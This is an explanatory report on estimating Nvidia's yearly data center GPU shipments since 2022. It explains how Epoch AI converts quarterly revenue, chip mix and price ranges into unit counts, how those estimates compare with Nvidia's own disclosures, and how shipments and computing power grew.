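# Nvidia data center GPU shipments per year since 2022 and how they are estimated

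## What counts as a shipped Nvidia GPU, and what does Nvidia disclose?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for games, but the same ability makes them well suited to training and running AI models. Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company, so the number of GPUs it ships to data centers each year is a fair guide to how fast the world's computing power for AI is growing. Nvidia does not publish that number regularly, so outsiders estimate it from the revenue Nvidia reports every quarter.

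Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, publishes the most open of the outside estimates, a free database called *AI Chip Sales*. Any such estimate depends on what it counts, so careful people can reach very different totals from the same facts.

### The chips

Nvidia has released a new generation of flagship AI GPU about every two years, usually with an upgraded version in between. The dates below come from Epoch AI, except for Rubin's, which comes from Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), where chief financial officer Colette Kress announced its first production shipments.

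| Chip | Generation | First shipped | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Ampere | June 2020 | Nvidia's main AI chip until late 2022; sales were falling by September 2023 |
| A800 | Ampere, for China | October 2022 | US banned exports in October 2023 |
| H100 | Hopper | By October 2022 | Outsold the A100 by January 2023 |
| H800 | Hopper, for China | Late 2022 | US banned exports in October 2023 |
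| H20 | Hopper, for China | February 2024 | US banned exports in April 2025 |
| H200 | Hopper | 2024 | An H100 with 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB |
| B200 | Blackwell | Late 2024 | Most of Nvidia's sales by mid-2025 |
| B300 | Blackwell Ultra | Mid-2025 | Two-thirds of Blackwell sales by October 2025 |
| Rubin | Rubin | August 2026 | Sold together with Nvidia's Vera CPU |

Nvidia keeps selling older GPUs well after a new generation launches. In the quarter to April 2025, Blackwell brought in nearly 70% of compute revenue, and Nvidia called the transition to Blackwell "nearly complete". Sales of the older H100 and H200 then rose the next quarter. Nvidia does not consistently break down sales by chip, so Epoch groups the H200 with the H100 and the B100 with the B200. The B100 is a weaker Blackwell chip that probably sold in small numbers.

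Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for China because US export rules limit how powerful a chip American companies may sell there. Epoch estimates that these chips made up around 15% of Nvidia's sales while their export was legal. In late 2025 Nvidia received a licence to sell the ordinary H200 in China. Kress reported no revenue from H200 sales there on Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in May, and in the quarter to July 2026 they made up less than 1% of data center revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Because of these sales, "excluding China" and "excluding the China versions" no longer describe quite the same set of chips.

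### Four decisions behind any total

A count of Nvidia's data center GPUs can include every model or only flagships such as the H100. Nvidia also sells cheaper server cards, such as the L40, which came out in early 2023. Epoch counts only flagships and treats L40 sales as zero because there is little information about them. One analyst whom Epoch cites forecast $2 to 3 billion of L40 sales for 2023, which would be 5 to 8% of Nvidia's compute revenue in the fiscal year that roughly matches 2023. The L40's share of units would be larger because it sells for less than the flagships.

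GPU counts also depend on whether one GPU means a package or a die, the piece of silicon inside it. Up to and including Hopper, each package held one large die, so the two counts were the same. A Blackwell package holds two large GPU dies that work together. Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in a rack called the NVL72, which contains 72 packages and therefore 144 dies, and either number can appear as "GPUs". A third unit, the GB200 "superchip", joins two B200 packages to one of Nvidia's Grace CPUs, so it counts as two GPUs by package and four by die.

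Nvidia's fiscal years also differ from calendar years. Each ends in late January and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2025, which ended on January 26, 2025, covers most of calendar 2024. Someone who mistakes fiscal 2025 for calendar 2025 will use $115.3 billion of data center revenue, when the fiscal 2026 figure of $193.7 billion is much closer. Epoch converts to calendar quarters by assuming that Nvidia sells chips at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. The quarter that ended on January 25, 2026 had 91 days, 25 of them in January, so this method assigns about 27% of its chips to calendar 2026. That share is slightly too low when sales are rising. Nvidia's forecast for the last quarter of fiscal 2027 includes an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing.

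A count also depends on whether it covers chips made, sold or installed. An H20 made in March 2025 that Nvidia could not export after the April ban was made but not sold, while a B300 in a warehouse waiting for a data center to get its power connection is sold but not installed. Epoch tries to count chips that Nvidia has delivered and that are ready to install, whether or not they are running yet. It does not subtract retired chips, so its cumulative totals measure what Nvidia has sold since 2022, not what is running today.

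### What Nvidia reports in dollars

Nvidia's Data Center division includes all its mainstream AI chips and excludes gaming cards and chips for cars. It has made up more than 80% of the company's revenue since 2024. In the quarter ending in October 2026, the division brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue, or 93%.

For years Nvidia divided data center revenue into compute and networking. Counting GPUs requires the compute figure, which covers GPUs, CPUs and servers, along with some software and rented cloud capacity. Networking covers the cables, switches and other parts that connect chips.

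| Fiscal period | Data center ($bn) | Compute ($bn) | Networking ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (roughly calendar 2022) | 15.0 | 11.3, partly estimated | 3.7, partly estimated |
| 2024 (roughly calendar 2023) | 47.5 | 38.9 | 8.6 |
| 2025 (roughly calendar 2024) | 115.3 | 102.3 | 13.0 |
| 2026 (roughly calendar 2025) | 193.7 | about 162 | about 31 |
| 2027, first quarter (to April 26, 2026) | 75.2 | 60.4 | 14.8 |
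| 2027, second quarter (to July 26, 2026) | 89.0 | about 71.5 | about 17.5 |
| 2027, third quarter (to October 25, 2026) | 107.6 | – | – |

The first three rows use Epoch's figures, with networking calculated as the total minus compute. Epoch found no explicit networking figure for fiscal 2023 and assumed that compute was 75% of the total. The fiscal 2026 row adds the final quarter to Epoch's figures for the first nine months ($131.4 billion, of which $111.0 billion was compute). Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4* gives $62.3 billion of data center revenue for that quarter. The growth rates that Nvidia published three months later imply that about $51 billion of it was compute.

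Nvidia's networking revenue has grown faster than its compute revenue. Compute fell from 89% of data center revenue in fiscal 2025 to 80% in the first quarter of fiscal 2027. One reason is that Nvidia counts the links between the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack as networking. In that quarter, data center revenue rose 92% from a year earlier while compute revenue rose only 77%, so using data center growth to estimate GPU growth gives too high a figure.

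Nvidia's compute revenue also includes software, cloud services and CPUs. Epoch estimates that software and cloud services brought in about $2 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $100 billion of compute revenue. CPUs are becoming a larger part. In May 2026, Kress expected nearly $20 billion of CPU revenue for the year, some of it from Vera chips that Nvidia sells without a GPU.

In its results of May 20, 2026, Nvidia (2026) began to divide data center revenue by type of customer. "Hyperscale" covers the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and "ACIE" covers AI clouds, industrial and enterprise customers. The May release still included compute and networking revenue "under the previous sub-markets", and the first-quarter figures in the table come from there. Nvidia's August results release (Nvidia, 2026) gave a data center total but no compute figure, so the second-quarter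 split in the table is inferred from Kress's remark on the earnings call that networking revenue had grown 18% since the previous quarter.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, explained the change to analysts by saying "we wanted you to understand our business better", and described how varied AI customers have become. The new split may well help investors do that, but it is nearly useless for counting GPUs because it shows revenue by customer rather than by product. Revenue from a hyperscaler can come from B300 GPUs, Vera CPUs or network switches.

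Nvidia also seems to have already changed how it divides revenue between the two customer groups. In May it reported first-quarter ACIE revenue of $37.4 billion. Fortune (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $40.3 billion for ACIE and $48.7 billion for hyperscale. But Kress described the ACIE figure as growth of 25%, which implies only about $32 billion in the first quarter. For hyperscale, the implied first-quarter figure is higher than the one Nvidia first reported. Nvidia most likely moved about $5 billion of first-quarter revenue from ACIE to hyperscale. For the third quarter, secwatch.observer lists $60.1 billion of hyperscale revenue and $47.5 billion of ACIE revenue.

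The change in reporting categories did not alter the data center total. Nvidia's $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026 was up 110% on the year, which implies $51.2 billion a year earlier. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* gave the same $51.2 billion at the time, under the old categories. All of this assumes that Nvidia's reported revenue is correct. US securities regulators have opened an early-stage inquiry into the company's accounting, according to press reports that Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* summarised in November 2026, but the inquiry's focus is unclear.

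### What Nvidia has said about units

Nvidia's most useful unit disclosure came from Huang in October 2025. According to Epoch, he said Nvidia had by then shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs, excluding China. The Hopper figure covers the H100 and H200 but not the H800 and H20.

The two numbers are in different units. Small print on Huang's slide read "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip", so he was counting each die in a Blackwell package as a GPU. Six million Blackwell GPUs by his count are 3 million packages, which is the number Epoch uses.

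Nvidia's revenue supports that reading. Compute revenue was $111.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025, and Blackwell had earned about $11 billion in the quarter before that period. Even if all of that revenue had come from Blackwell, 6 million packages would average about $20,000 each, below the $30,000 to $40,000 that Huang said in 2024 a B200 would cost.

The choice of unit changes how Blackwell compares with Hopper. In Huang's units, Blackwell had sold 6 million after about a year on the market, 50% more than Hopper's 4 million after three years. In packages, Blackwell had reached three-quarters of Hopper's total. That is still a much faster start, but comparing 6 million with 4 million wrongly suggests that Nvidia had shipped more Blackwell packages than Hopper packages.

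The disclosure gives running totals for two generations without dividing them by year, and it omits the A100 and every chip sold in China. Both figures are in whole millions, which is imprecise for a total of 4 million. Epoch supposes that the chief executive of a listed company would round down if he rounded at all, which would make the true numbers a little higher. The disclosure is still the best available check on estimates built from revenue, and Epoch uses it for that purpose.

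Nvidia mentions other unit figures in passing, mostly for particular customers. For example, Epoch reports that Nvidia said hyperscalers were deploying almost 1,000 NVL72 racks a week by April 2025, or about 72,000 packages a week. That rate covers only hyperscalers at that time.

The unit figures in Kress's prepared remarks on the 2026 calls are of the same kind and concern future deployments. In May she said that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, would add more than 1 million Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, starting that year. In August she said AWS would receive a further 2 million between that quarter and the second quarter of fiscal 2029, which ends in mid-2028. Spread evenly, that would be 250,000 a quarter. She also estimated that a site in Ohio, which OpenAI will use, could hold about 1.5 million GPUs in each generation of equipment.

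These figures are deployment plans, so adding them to a shipment total would count chips that Nvidia has not yet made. Kress also did not specify whether they count packages or dies, so the August AWS order could mean either 2 million packages or 1 million. None of these figures updates Huang's totals from October 2025. In May 2026, Kress gave investors a combined total for Blackwell and Rubin in revenue rather than units, at $1 trillion from 2025 through calendar 2027.

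## How is revenue turned into a number of GPUs?

To turn Nvidia's revenue into units, outsiders have to estimate what each chip sells for and how much of the revenue it brings in. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its model does this, and the code is public. For each chip in each quarter, the model calculates:

> units = compute revenue × hardware share × the chip's share of revenue ÷ the chip's average selling price

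Compute revenue comes from Nvidia's quarterly results, though outsiders have had to infer it since August 2026. The hardware share is the fraction of that revenue left after removing software and cloud services, which Nvidia includes in compute. Epoch estimates this share at 95% to 99%, a range that changes the unit count by only about 4%, so most of the uncertainty comes from the revenue mix and the prices.

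### How Epoch divides revenue between chips

Epoch infers the revenue mix mostly from what Nvidia's executives say about each quarter. Sometimes the executives give figures that Epoch can use directly in the formula, such as Blackwell's "nearly 70%" of compute revenue in the quarter to April 2025. Kress also reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for that quarter on Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

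Other Nvidia remarks need more interpretation. In mid-2025, Nvidia described B300 sales as "tens of billions" of dollars, which Epoch took to mean perhaps half of Blackwell revenue. Based on China's 19% share of data center revenue, Epoch assigned about 20% of compute revenue to the A800 and H800. The H100's share includes revenue from cards that Epoch leaves out, such as the L40.

A chip's share of revenue can be very different from its share of units. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped about 59,000 A100s and 57,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2023, but at Epoch's prices the H100s brought in more than twice as much revenue.

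### What Nvidia receives for each chip

Nvidia may not have published a list price for a flagship AI product since a server it launched in 2020, so Epoch collects prices from press reports and analysts and chooses a range for each chip. The midpoints below are geometric means (the square root of the product of the low and high prices).

| Chip | Period | Epoch's price range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
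| A100 | 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H100/H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $30,700 |
| H100/H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 |
| H100/H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 |
| H800 | 2022–2023 | $25,000–35,000 | $29,600 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 | $11,400 |
| GB200 | 2024 onwards | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 |
| GB300 | 2025 onwards | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 |

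Epoch prices all Blackwell chips as GB200s or GB300s, the versions sold with Grace CPUs, because most of them ship in NVL72 racks.

Many reported prices are for a whole server or rack, and Nvidia often receives only part of that money. In *Nvidia's Ramp*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2023) describe how an H100 reaches its buyer. They write for SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm and one of Epoch's main sources for prices. TSMC makes the chip, Foxconn mounts it on a module, and Wistron joins eight modules, four switches and a cooling system into a baseboard. Nvidia records its revenue when it sells the baseboard to a server maker. The server maker adds the remaining parts and sells the finished machine for more, but Nvidia receives none of the difference.

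SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that an eight-GPU H100 server cost about $270,000, including $195,000 for the GPUs. That is $34,000 per GPU for the whole server, or $24,000 for the GPU alone. The higher figure would be right if Nvidia sold only complete servers. But according to a 2023 article that Epoch cites, Nvidia's own H100 servers made up 20% of its data center revenue, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro sold or assembled the other servers. By those numbers, parts other than GPUs brought in only 5 or 6% of Nvidia's data center revenue, and some of them counted as networking. Epoch does not model this non-GPU revenue separately, but makes its price ranges wide enough to allow for it.

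CNBC reported in 2023 that a single A100 cost about $10,000, and the Financial Times reported about the same price for the A800. Nvidia's 2020 server with eight A100s had a list price of $199,000, or about $25,000 per A100, before any bulk discount. Epoch's range starts at the single-chip price and extends higher to allow for some server revenue.

**H100 and H200.** SemiAnalysis put the average H100 price at $24,000 in 2023 and gave the same figure for the H100 and H200 in 2024. In September 2024 it told the Financial Times that Nvidia had recently cut the H100's price to between $20,000 and $23,000. By 2025 it estimated that the largest buyers paid $190,000 for an eight-GPU server, or just under $24,000 per GPU including the rest of the server. In March 2024, CNBC reported analyst estimates of $25,000 to $40,000 but didn't make clear whether they covered the chip or the server.

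Epoch's price ranges for 2023 and 2024 are entirely above SemiAnalysis's figure of $24,000. H100s were scarce in 2023, and Epoch could not find another report of anyone paying so little. Using $24,000 would raise the 2023 count of H100s by 28%. Epoch raised its range for 2024 and 2025, partly to allow for server revenue and partly because of Huang's disclosure of Hopper shipments.

The H200 is another reason to expect a higher average price. Its extra 61 GB of memory costs Nvidia around $1,000. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs, so it charges about four times what a product costs to make. At that markup, the extra memory would add around $4,000 to the price. SemiAnalysis's identical prices for the H100 and H200 are therefore probably rounded.

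Reuters reported that eight-GPU H800 servers sold for 2 million yuan, or about $280,000. This is close to SemiAnalysis's price for an H100 server, so the two chips probably cost about the same. The H20 was much cheaper, at $12,000 to $15,000 per card, according to Reuters in February 2024. A year later, Reuters reported that analysts estimated Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for over $12 billion in revenue, or just over $12,000 each. Epoch's quarterly estimates for 2024 add up to about 960,000 H20s. This agreement makes both estimates more credible, but less so if the analysts also divided revenue by a reported price, as Epoch does.

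SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 NVL72 rack costs $3.2 to 3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 for each of its 72 GPUs. The bank HSBC estimates $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Both estimates include networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately. Networking was 18% of data center revenue in a quarter that Epoch examined, and Epoch treats that as a rough upper limit on networking's share of the rack price. Subtracting the full 18% leaves $36,000 to $40,000 per GPU from SemiAnalysis's estimate and about $30,000 from HSBC's.

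Epoch considered a price range of $35,000 to $40,000, then widened it to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled". Some evidence suggests lower prices. HSBC priced a GB200 superchip at $60,000 to $70,000, or $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU. Epoch also estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, which implies a price of $25,000 to $32,000 at a margin of 75 to 80%. Epoch gives this estimate less weight because nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on the B200 itself.

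Epoch estimates the GB300 price by adding 10 to 20% to the GB200 price. HSBC's price estimates for the GB200 and GB300 racks differ by about 15%, and the B300's extra memory alone could add $6,000. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 to 4 million per GB300 rack, or $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU, but it buys far fewer AI chips than the hyperscalers do.

### One quarter worked in full

The quarter that ended on April 27, 2025 is a good example because Nvidia disclosed so much about its sales. Nvidia (2025) reported compute revenue of $34.155 billion. Assuming 97% of that came from hardware, the middle of Epoch's range, hardware revenue was $33.1 billion. Blackwell made up about 70% of compute revenue, and H20 sales of $4.6 billion made up another 13.5%. The remaining 16.5% is counted as H100 and H200 sales. All Blackwell revenue is converted to GPUs at the GB200 price because Nvidia did not expect to ship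 GB300 systems in volume until the following quarter.

| Chip | Share of compute revenue | Hardware revenue | Price per GPU | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell (GB200) | 70.0% | $23.2bn | $37,200 | 623,000 |
| H20 | 13.5% | $4.5bn | $11,400 | 391,000 |
| H100/H200 | 16.5% | $5.5bn | $25,600 | 214,000 |
| Total | 100% | $33.1bn | $27,000 (average) | 1,228,000 |

The cheap H20 makes up 13.5% of the revenue but 32% of the GPUs, so leaving out China would lower this quarter's GPU total by nearly a third.

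If only the Blackwell price changes, to $33,000, the low end of Epoch's range, the same revenue implies 703,000 Blackwell GPUs and a total of 1.31 million for all chips. At $42,000, it implies 552,000 Blackwell GPUs and a total of 1.16 million.

The vagueness of "nearly 70%" matters less. If Blackwell's true share was 67% instead of 70%, and the H100 and H200 made up the difference, there would be 27,000 fewer Blackwell GPUs and 39,000 more Hopper GPUs, raising the total by 1%.

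The rate at which hyperscalers were installing NVL72 racks is a rough check on the estimate. On the earnings call for the quarter, Kress said they were "each" deploying about 72,000 Blackwell GPUs a week. The figure almost certainly describes the hyperscalers together, which is how Epoch reads it. If it applied to each company, just three of them would have needed 2.8 million GPUs a quarter, at a cost of more than $100 billion, three times Nvidia's compute revenue. The estimate for the worked quarter averages 48,000 Blackwell GPUs a week. A rate of 72,000 by the time of the call is plausible, since Nvidia was still increasing production.

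### How price ranges become a 90% interval

Epoch models each price as a log-normal distribution rather than a single value, so the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve. If $33,000 and $42,000 are the 5th and 95th percentiles for the GB200, the median is $37,200. The standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(42 ÷ 33) ÷ 3.29, or about 0.07, so a typical error is around 7%.

The model then draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the number of units, and repeats this many times. The middle result is Epoch's median estimate. The 90% interval excludes the lowest 5% and highest 5% of results.

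Sampling the three prices in the worked quarter independently gives a 90% interval of roughly 1.13 to 1.33 million GPUs. The total would be 1.08 million if all three prices were at the top of their ranges and 1.40 million if all were at the bottom. The sampled interval is narrower because, when errors are independent, a price that is too high often coincides with another that is too low. The true uncertainty is larger if one mistake, such as a wrong guess about server revenue, shifts every price in the same direction.

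Epoch AI's median estimate for the last quarter of 2024 is 681,000 H100 and H200 GPUs, with a 90% interval of 580,000 to 797,000. The top of that interval is 37% above the bottom, compared with 28% for the 2024 price range, because the other inputs are also uncertain. Epoch notes that most intervals in its database span a factor of about two, so this one is fairly narrow.

### How the model compares with Nvidia's own count

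Huang's disclosure of October 2025 allows a direct comparison, with Blackwell counted in packages and China excluded.

| Generation | Epoch's model | Nvidia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100/H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million | 2% too low |

The combined total is very close, but only because the two errors offset each other.

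The Blackwell gap is too large to be explained by rounding. Huang counted 6 million dies, whereas Epoch's 2.54 million packages contain 5.1 million. Epoch suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell, but this would probably explain only about half of the 460,000 missing Blackwell GPUs. The 300,000 extra Hopper GPUs represent about $9 billion, which would buy around 220,000 Blackwell GPUs at Epoch's prices.

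Lower Blackwell prices could account for the rest. Epoch's model implies about $100 billion of Blackwell revenue, or an average of about $33,000 per GPU if Nvidia shipped 3 million. Adding the extra $9 billion from Hopper would raise the average to about $36,000. Both figures are below the model's average of about $39,000, and they fit HSBC's estimates better than SemiAnalysis's. Epoch also points out that standalone B200s and B300s cost slightly less than the versions in GB200 and GB300 systems, and that the B100 is cheaper still. If Nvidia sold many of these, the average price would be lower.

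Estimates of Hopper revenue differ more than estimates of Hopper units. Huang said Nvidia had earned $100 billion from its 4 million Hopper GPUs, or $25,000 each. Epoch's revenue mix gives Hopper about $126 billion. That would be 5 million GPUs at $25,000 each, or 5.25 million at SemiAnalysis's price of $24,000. Epoch's model estimates only 4.3 million because its average price is close to $30,000.

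Epoch lists several possible reasons for the $26 billion gap:

- Huang may have rounded heavily.
- Epoch's Hopper figure includes L40 sales. These would have to be near $20 billion to explain most of the gap, many times the one forecast Epoch found.
- Epoch's figure also includes some server revenue, although Huang's total arguably should too.
- Software and cloud services may be larger than Epoch assumes. They would have to be about a fifth of compute revenue to close the gap alone, far above Epoch's estimate.
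- Epoch may have assigned too little revenue to the A100 or Blackwell, though it considers Nvidia's comments on the split fairly specific.

Heavy rounding combined with some server and L40 revenue seems the most likely explanation, since none of the other causes looks large enough.

The fairly close match on Hopper units is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch found a bug in January 2026 that had made the model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing it lowered the prices, which raised the H100 and H200 count above Nvidia's disclosure. Epoch then "slightly revised" its price assumptions upwards, and the cumulative count ended up almost where it had been before the fix.

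The *Methodology* still seems to reflect the older prices in places. It describes the H800's range of $25,000 to $35,000 as identical to the H100's, but the H100's range for 2023 now starts at $27,000.

It is sensible for Epoch to use Nvidia's disclosure to choose prices, because the disclosure is better evidence than most press reports, but this means the Hopper match is not an independent test of the model. Epoch does not report adjusting its Blackwell prices this way, so the 15% shortfall for Blackwell is probably a better guide to how far off the model can be for a new generation.

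## How many GPUs shipped each year, and how fast has the number grown?

Nvidia shipped about 0.8 million flagship AI GPUs in 2022 and about 4.5 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. Most of that growth came in 2024, when shipments tripled. In 2025 they rose only 16%, but the computing power Nvidia sold grew 2.7-fold because the new GPUs were much more powerful.

| Calendar year | A100 | H100/H200 | China versions | Blackwell | Total (millions) |
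|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, from January 31 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.03 | – | 0.77 |
| 2023 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.21 | – | 1.29 |
| 2024 | – | 2.67 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 3.84 |
| 2025, last quarter calculated | – | 0.71 | 0.53 | 3.22 | 4.46 |

These totals are sums of the median quarterly estimates in Epoch's January 2026 release, and they count each Blackwell package as one GPU. Some rows are off by 0.01 because of rounding. Epoch's data begin on January 31, 2022, so the 2022 total omits the first 30 days of the year. If Nvidia sold chips at the same rate in those days as in the rest of the quarter, the 2022 total would be about 0.84 million.

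The January release's data ends on October 26, 2025, with 3.58 million GPUs for the year to that date. Epoch AI's later spending figures cover the rest of the year. Epoch estimates that buyers spent $0.61 billion on H100s and H200s, $15.5 billion on GB200s and $32.0 billion on GB300s in the last quarter of 2025. Dividing these amounts by Epoch's prices of $26,000, $37,000 and $43,000 per GPU gives about 1.19 million GPUs for the quarter.

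That count is a calculation, not a figure from Epoch, but it agrees with one that Epoch published. *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing* (Duprey, 2026) quotes Epoch's estimate that Nvidia sold computing power equal to 2,957,362 H100s that quarter. The calculated count converts to 2.96 million H100 equivalents. Both numbers come from Epoch's model, so the match confirms the arithmetic but not the model's accuracy.

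Epoch gives a 90% interval for each chip in each quarter, but adding up the quarterly limits does not produce a 90% interval for the year. For the H100 and H200 in 2024, the lower limits add up to 2.28 million and the upper limits to 3.14 million, but shipments would reach those extremes only if every quarter's estimate were badly wrong in the same direction. If the quarterly errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the interval would be roughly 2.47 to 2.91 million. The width of the correct interval is probably between these two, since an error in the 2024 price would affect all four quarters. Finding it would require adding up the year's GPUs in each run of the model and taking the 5th and 95th percentiles of those totals.

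### What drove each year

In 2022, nine in ten of the flagship GPUs Nvidia shipped were A100s. The H100 became the main model in 2023, when its quarterly shipments rose from 57,000 in the first quarter to 422,000 in the fourth. The A800 and H800 made up 16% of that year's GPUs. Their combined shipments fell from 85,000 in the third quarter to 29,000 in the fourth, when the US banned their export.

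Shipments of the H100 and H200 tripled to 2.67 million in 2024. Nvidia also shipped almost a million H20s to China, a quarter of all its flagship GPUs that year. It shipped another 200,000 Blackwell GPUs in the last three months of the year.

Blackwell made up 72% of the GPUs Nvidia shipped in 2025, with about 1.72 million B200s and 1.50 million B300s. Shipments of the H100 and H200 fell by almost three-quarters, and H20 shipments nearly stopped after the April export ban. Excluding the H20, Nvidia's total shipments grew by 37% in 2025 instead of 16%.

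Nvidia's compute revenue grew by about 58% between the two fiscal years that roughly match 2024 and 2025, much faster than its shipments. Revenue per GPU rose by more than a third as buyers moved from Hopper GPUs, including cheap H20s, to Blackwell.

The 16% growth estimate for 2025 is also sensitive to errors in the model. Epoch's count of Blackwell GPUs through October 2025 was 460,000 lower than Nvidia's own. Adding all 460,000 to the 2025 total would raise that year's growth to 28%. Counting dies instead of packages would raise it to about 90%.

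### Fewer GPUs, more computing power

An H20 and a B300 each count as one GPU, although the B300 can do about 17 times as many calculations per second. Epoch AI therefore also converts its counts to H100-equivalents. It multiplies the number of chips of each type by that type's peak number of 8-bit operations per second, then divides by the H100's. Epoch chose 8-bit operations because AI companies now widely use them to train and run models.

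On this scale an A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100, an H20 as 0.15, and a B200 or B300 as 2.53. In the last quarter of 2024, for example, Nvidia shipped:

- 681,000 H100s and H200s, worth 681,000 H100-equivalents
- 325,000 H20s, worth 49,000
- 201,000 B200s, worth 508,000

The quarter's total was 1.21 million GPUs, or 1.24 million H100-equivalents. The B200s made up a sixth of the GPUs and two-fifths of the computing power.

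| Thousands | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022: GPUs | 148 (from January 31) | 226 | 221 | 174 |
| 2022: H100-equivalents | 47 (from January 31) | 71 | 74 | 77 |
| 2023: GPUs | 152 | 274 | 400 | 466 |
| 2023: H100-equivalents | 92 | 212 | 343 | 450 |
| 2024: GPUs | 690 | 873 | 1,066 | 1,208 |
| 2024: H100-equivalents | 571 | 682 | 832 | 1,238 |
| 2025: GPUs | 1,212 | 1,032 | 1,032 | 1,188 (calculated) |
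| 2025: H100-equivalents | 1,699 | 1,897 | 2,373 | 2,957 |

Between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia's quarterly shipments fell by 15%, from 1.21 to 1.03 million GPUs, while the computing power it sold nearly doubled. The whole fall in units came from the loss of the H20, which had contributed only 4% of the computing power in the last quarter of 2024. Shipments of all other flagship GPUs rose by 15% over the same period.

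Similarly, when the H100 replaced the A100, Nvidia shipped a third fewer GPUs in the first quarter of 2023 than in the second quarter of 2022, but their combined computing power was 28% higher. A drop in units when a new generation arrives is therefore poor evidence that demand for AI chips is falling.

| Year | GPUs (millions) | Growth | H100-equivalents (millions) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
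| 2022, adjusted for January | 0.84 | – | 0.29 | – |
| 2023 | 1.29 | 1.5× | 1.10 | 3.7× |
| 2024 | 3.84 | 3.0× | 3.32 | 3.0× |
| 2025 | 4.46 | 1.2× | 8.93 | 2.7× |

The two measures grew equally fast in 2024 only because weak H20s lowered the average computing power per GPU as much as the first Blackwells raised it.

H100-equivalents are a rough measure because they are based on the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real workloads may not reach. They also count the B200 and B300 as equally powerful. Epoch's spending data use a different measure, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. By that measure, a GB300 is about 1.5 times as powerful as a GB200, and the computing power Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2025 would be about a third larger.

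### What the published growth rates measure

Most of Epoch's published growth rates are for the computing power of AI chips from all the companies it tracks, including Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, rather than for the number of Nvidia GPUs.

| Published growth | What grew | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3× a year | Computing power sold per quarter | 2022 to 2025 |
| About 6× | Computing power sold per quarter | 2023 |
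| 2.5× a year | Computing power sold per quarter | Since 2024 |
| 2.7× | New computing power per year | 2025 compared with 2024 |
| About 3× | Total computing power sold to date | During 2025 |
| 2.6× | Total computing power sold to date | Year to mid-2026 |

Epoch's January 2026 figure of 3.3× a year comes from an exponential trend fitted to quarterly sales, with a doubling time of seven months and a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1× a year. Epoch describes this in its headline as growth in "total available computing capacity", but the trend is for new sales. Its data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in 2024, so part of the measured growth comes from adding these companies. Epoch considers the effect minimal because the companies missing from the earlier data made less than 10% of the chips in early 2024.

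*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, October 2026) estimates growth of 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate at roughly 6×, which it attributes to the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 and to Nvidia's new H100. The January estimate of 3.3× averages the rapid growth of 2023 with the slower growth that followed, so it is compatible with the 2.5× estimate, which is a better guide to the current pace. Epoch sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Rubin.

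Growth in Nvidia's own sales slowed in much the same way. Measured from the last quarter of one year to the last quarter of the next, the computing power it sold grew 5.8× in 2023, 2.8× in 2024 and 2.4× in 2025. The number of GPUs grew 2.7× in 2023 and 2.6× in 2024, then fell 2% in 2025. The 2023 figure of 5.8× is higher than the 3.7× in the annual table because H100 sales were concentrated late in the year.

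Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, attribute part of the growth since 2024 to Google's TPU chips rather than Nvidia's. Google buys these chips through the chip designer Broadcom, which shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That was about 65% more than in the previous quarter, and their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

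The total stock of chips can also grow much faster than yearly sales. Nvidia shipped 5.9 million flagship GPUs from early 2022 through the end of 2024. It shipped another 4.5 million in 2025, which increased the total by 76%, even though annual shipments rose by only 16%. If Nvidia had shipped the same number in 2025 as in 2024, the total would still have grown by 65%.

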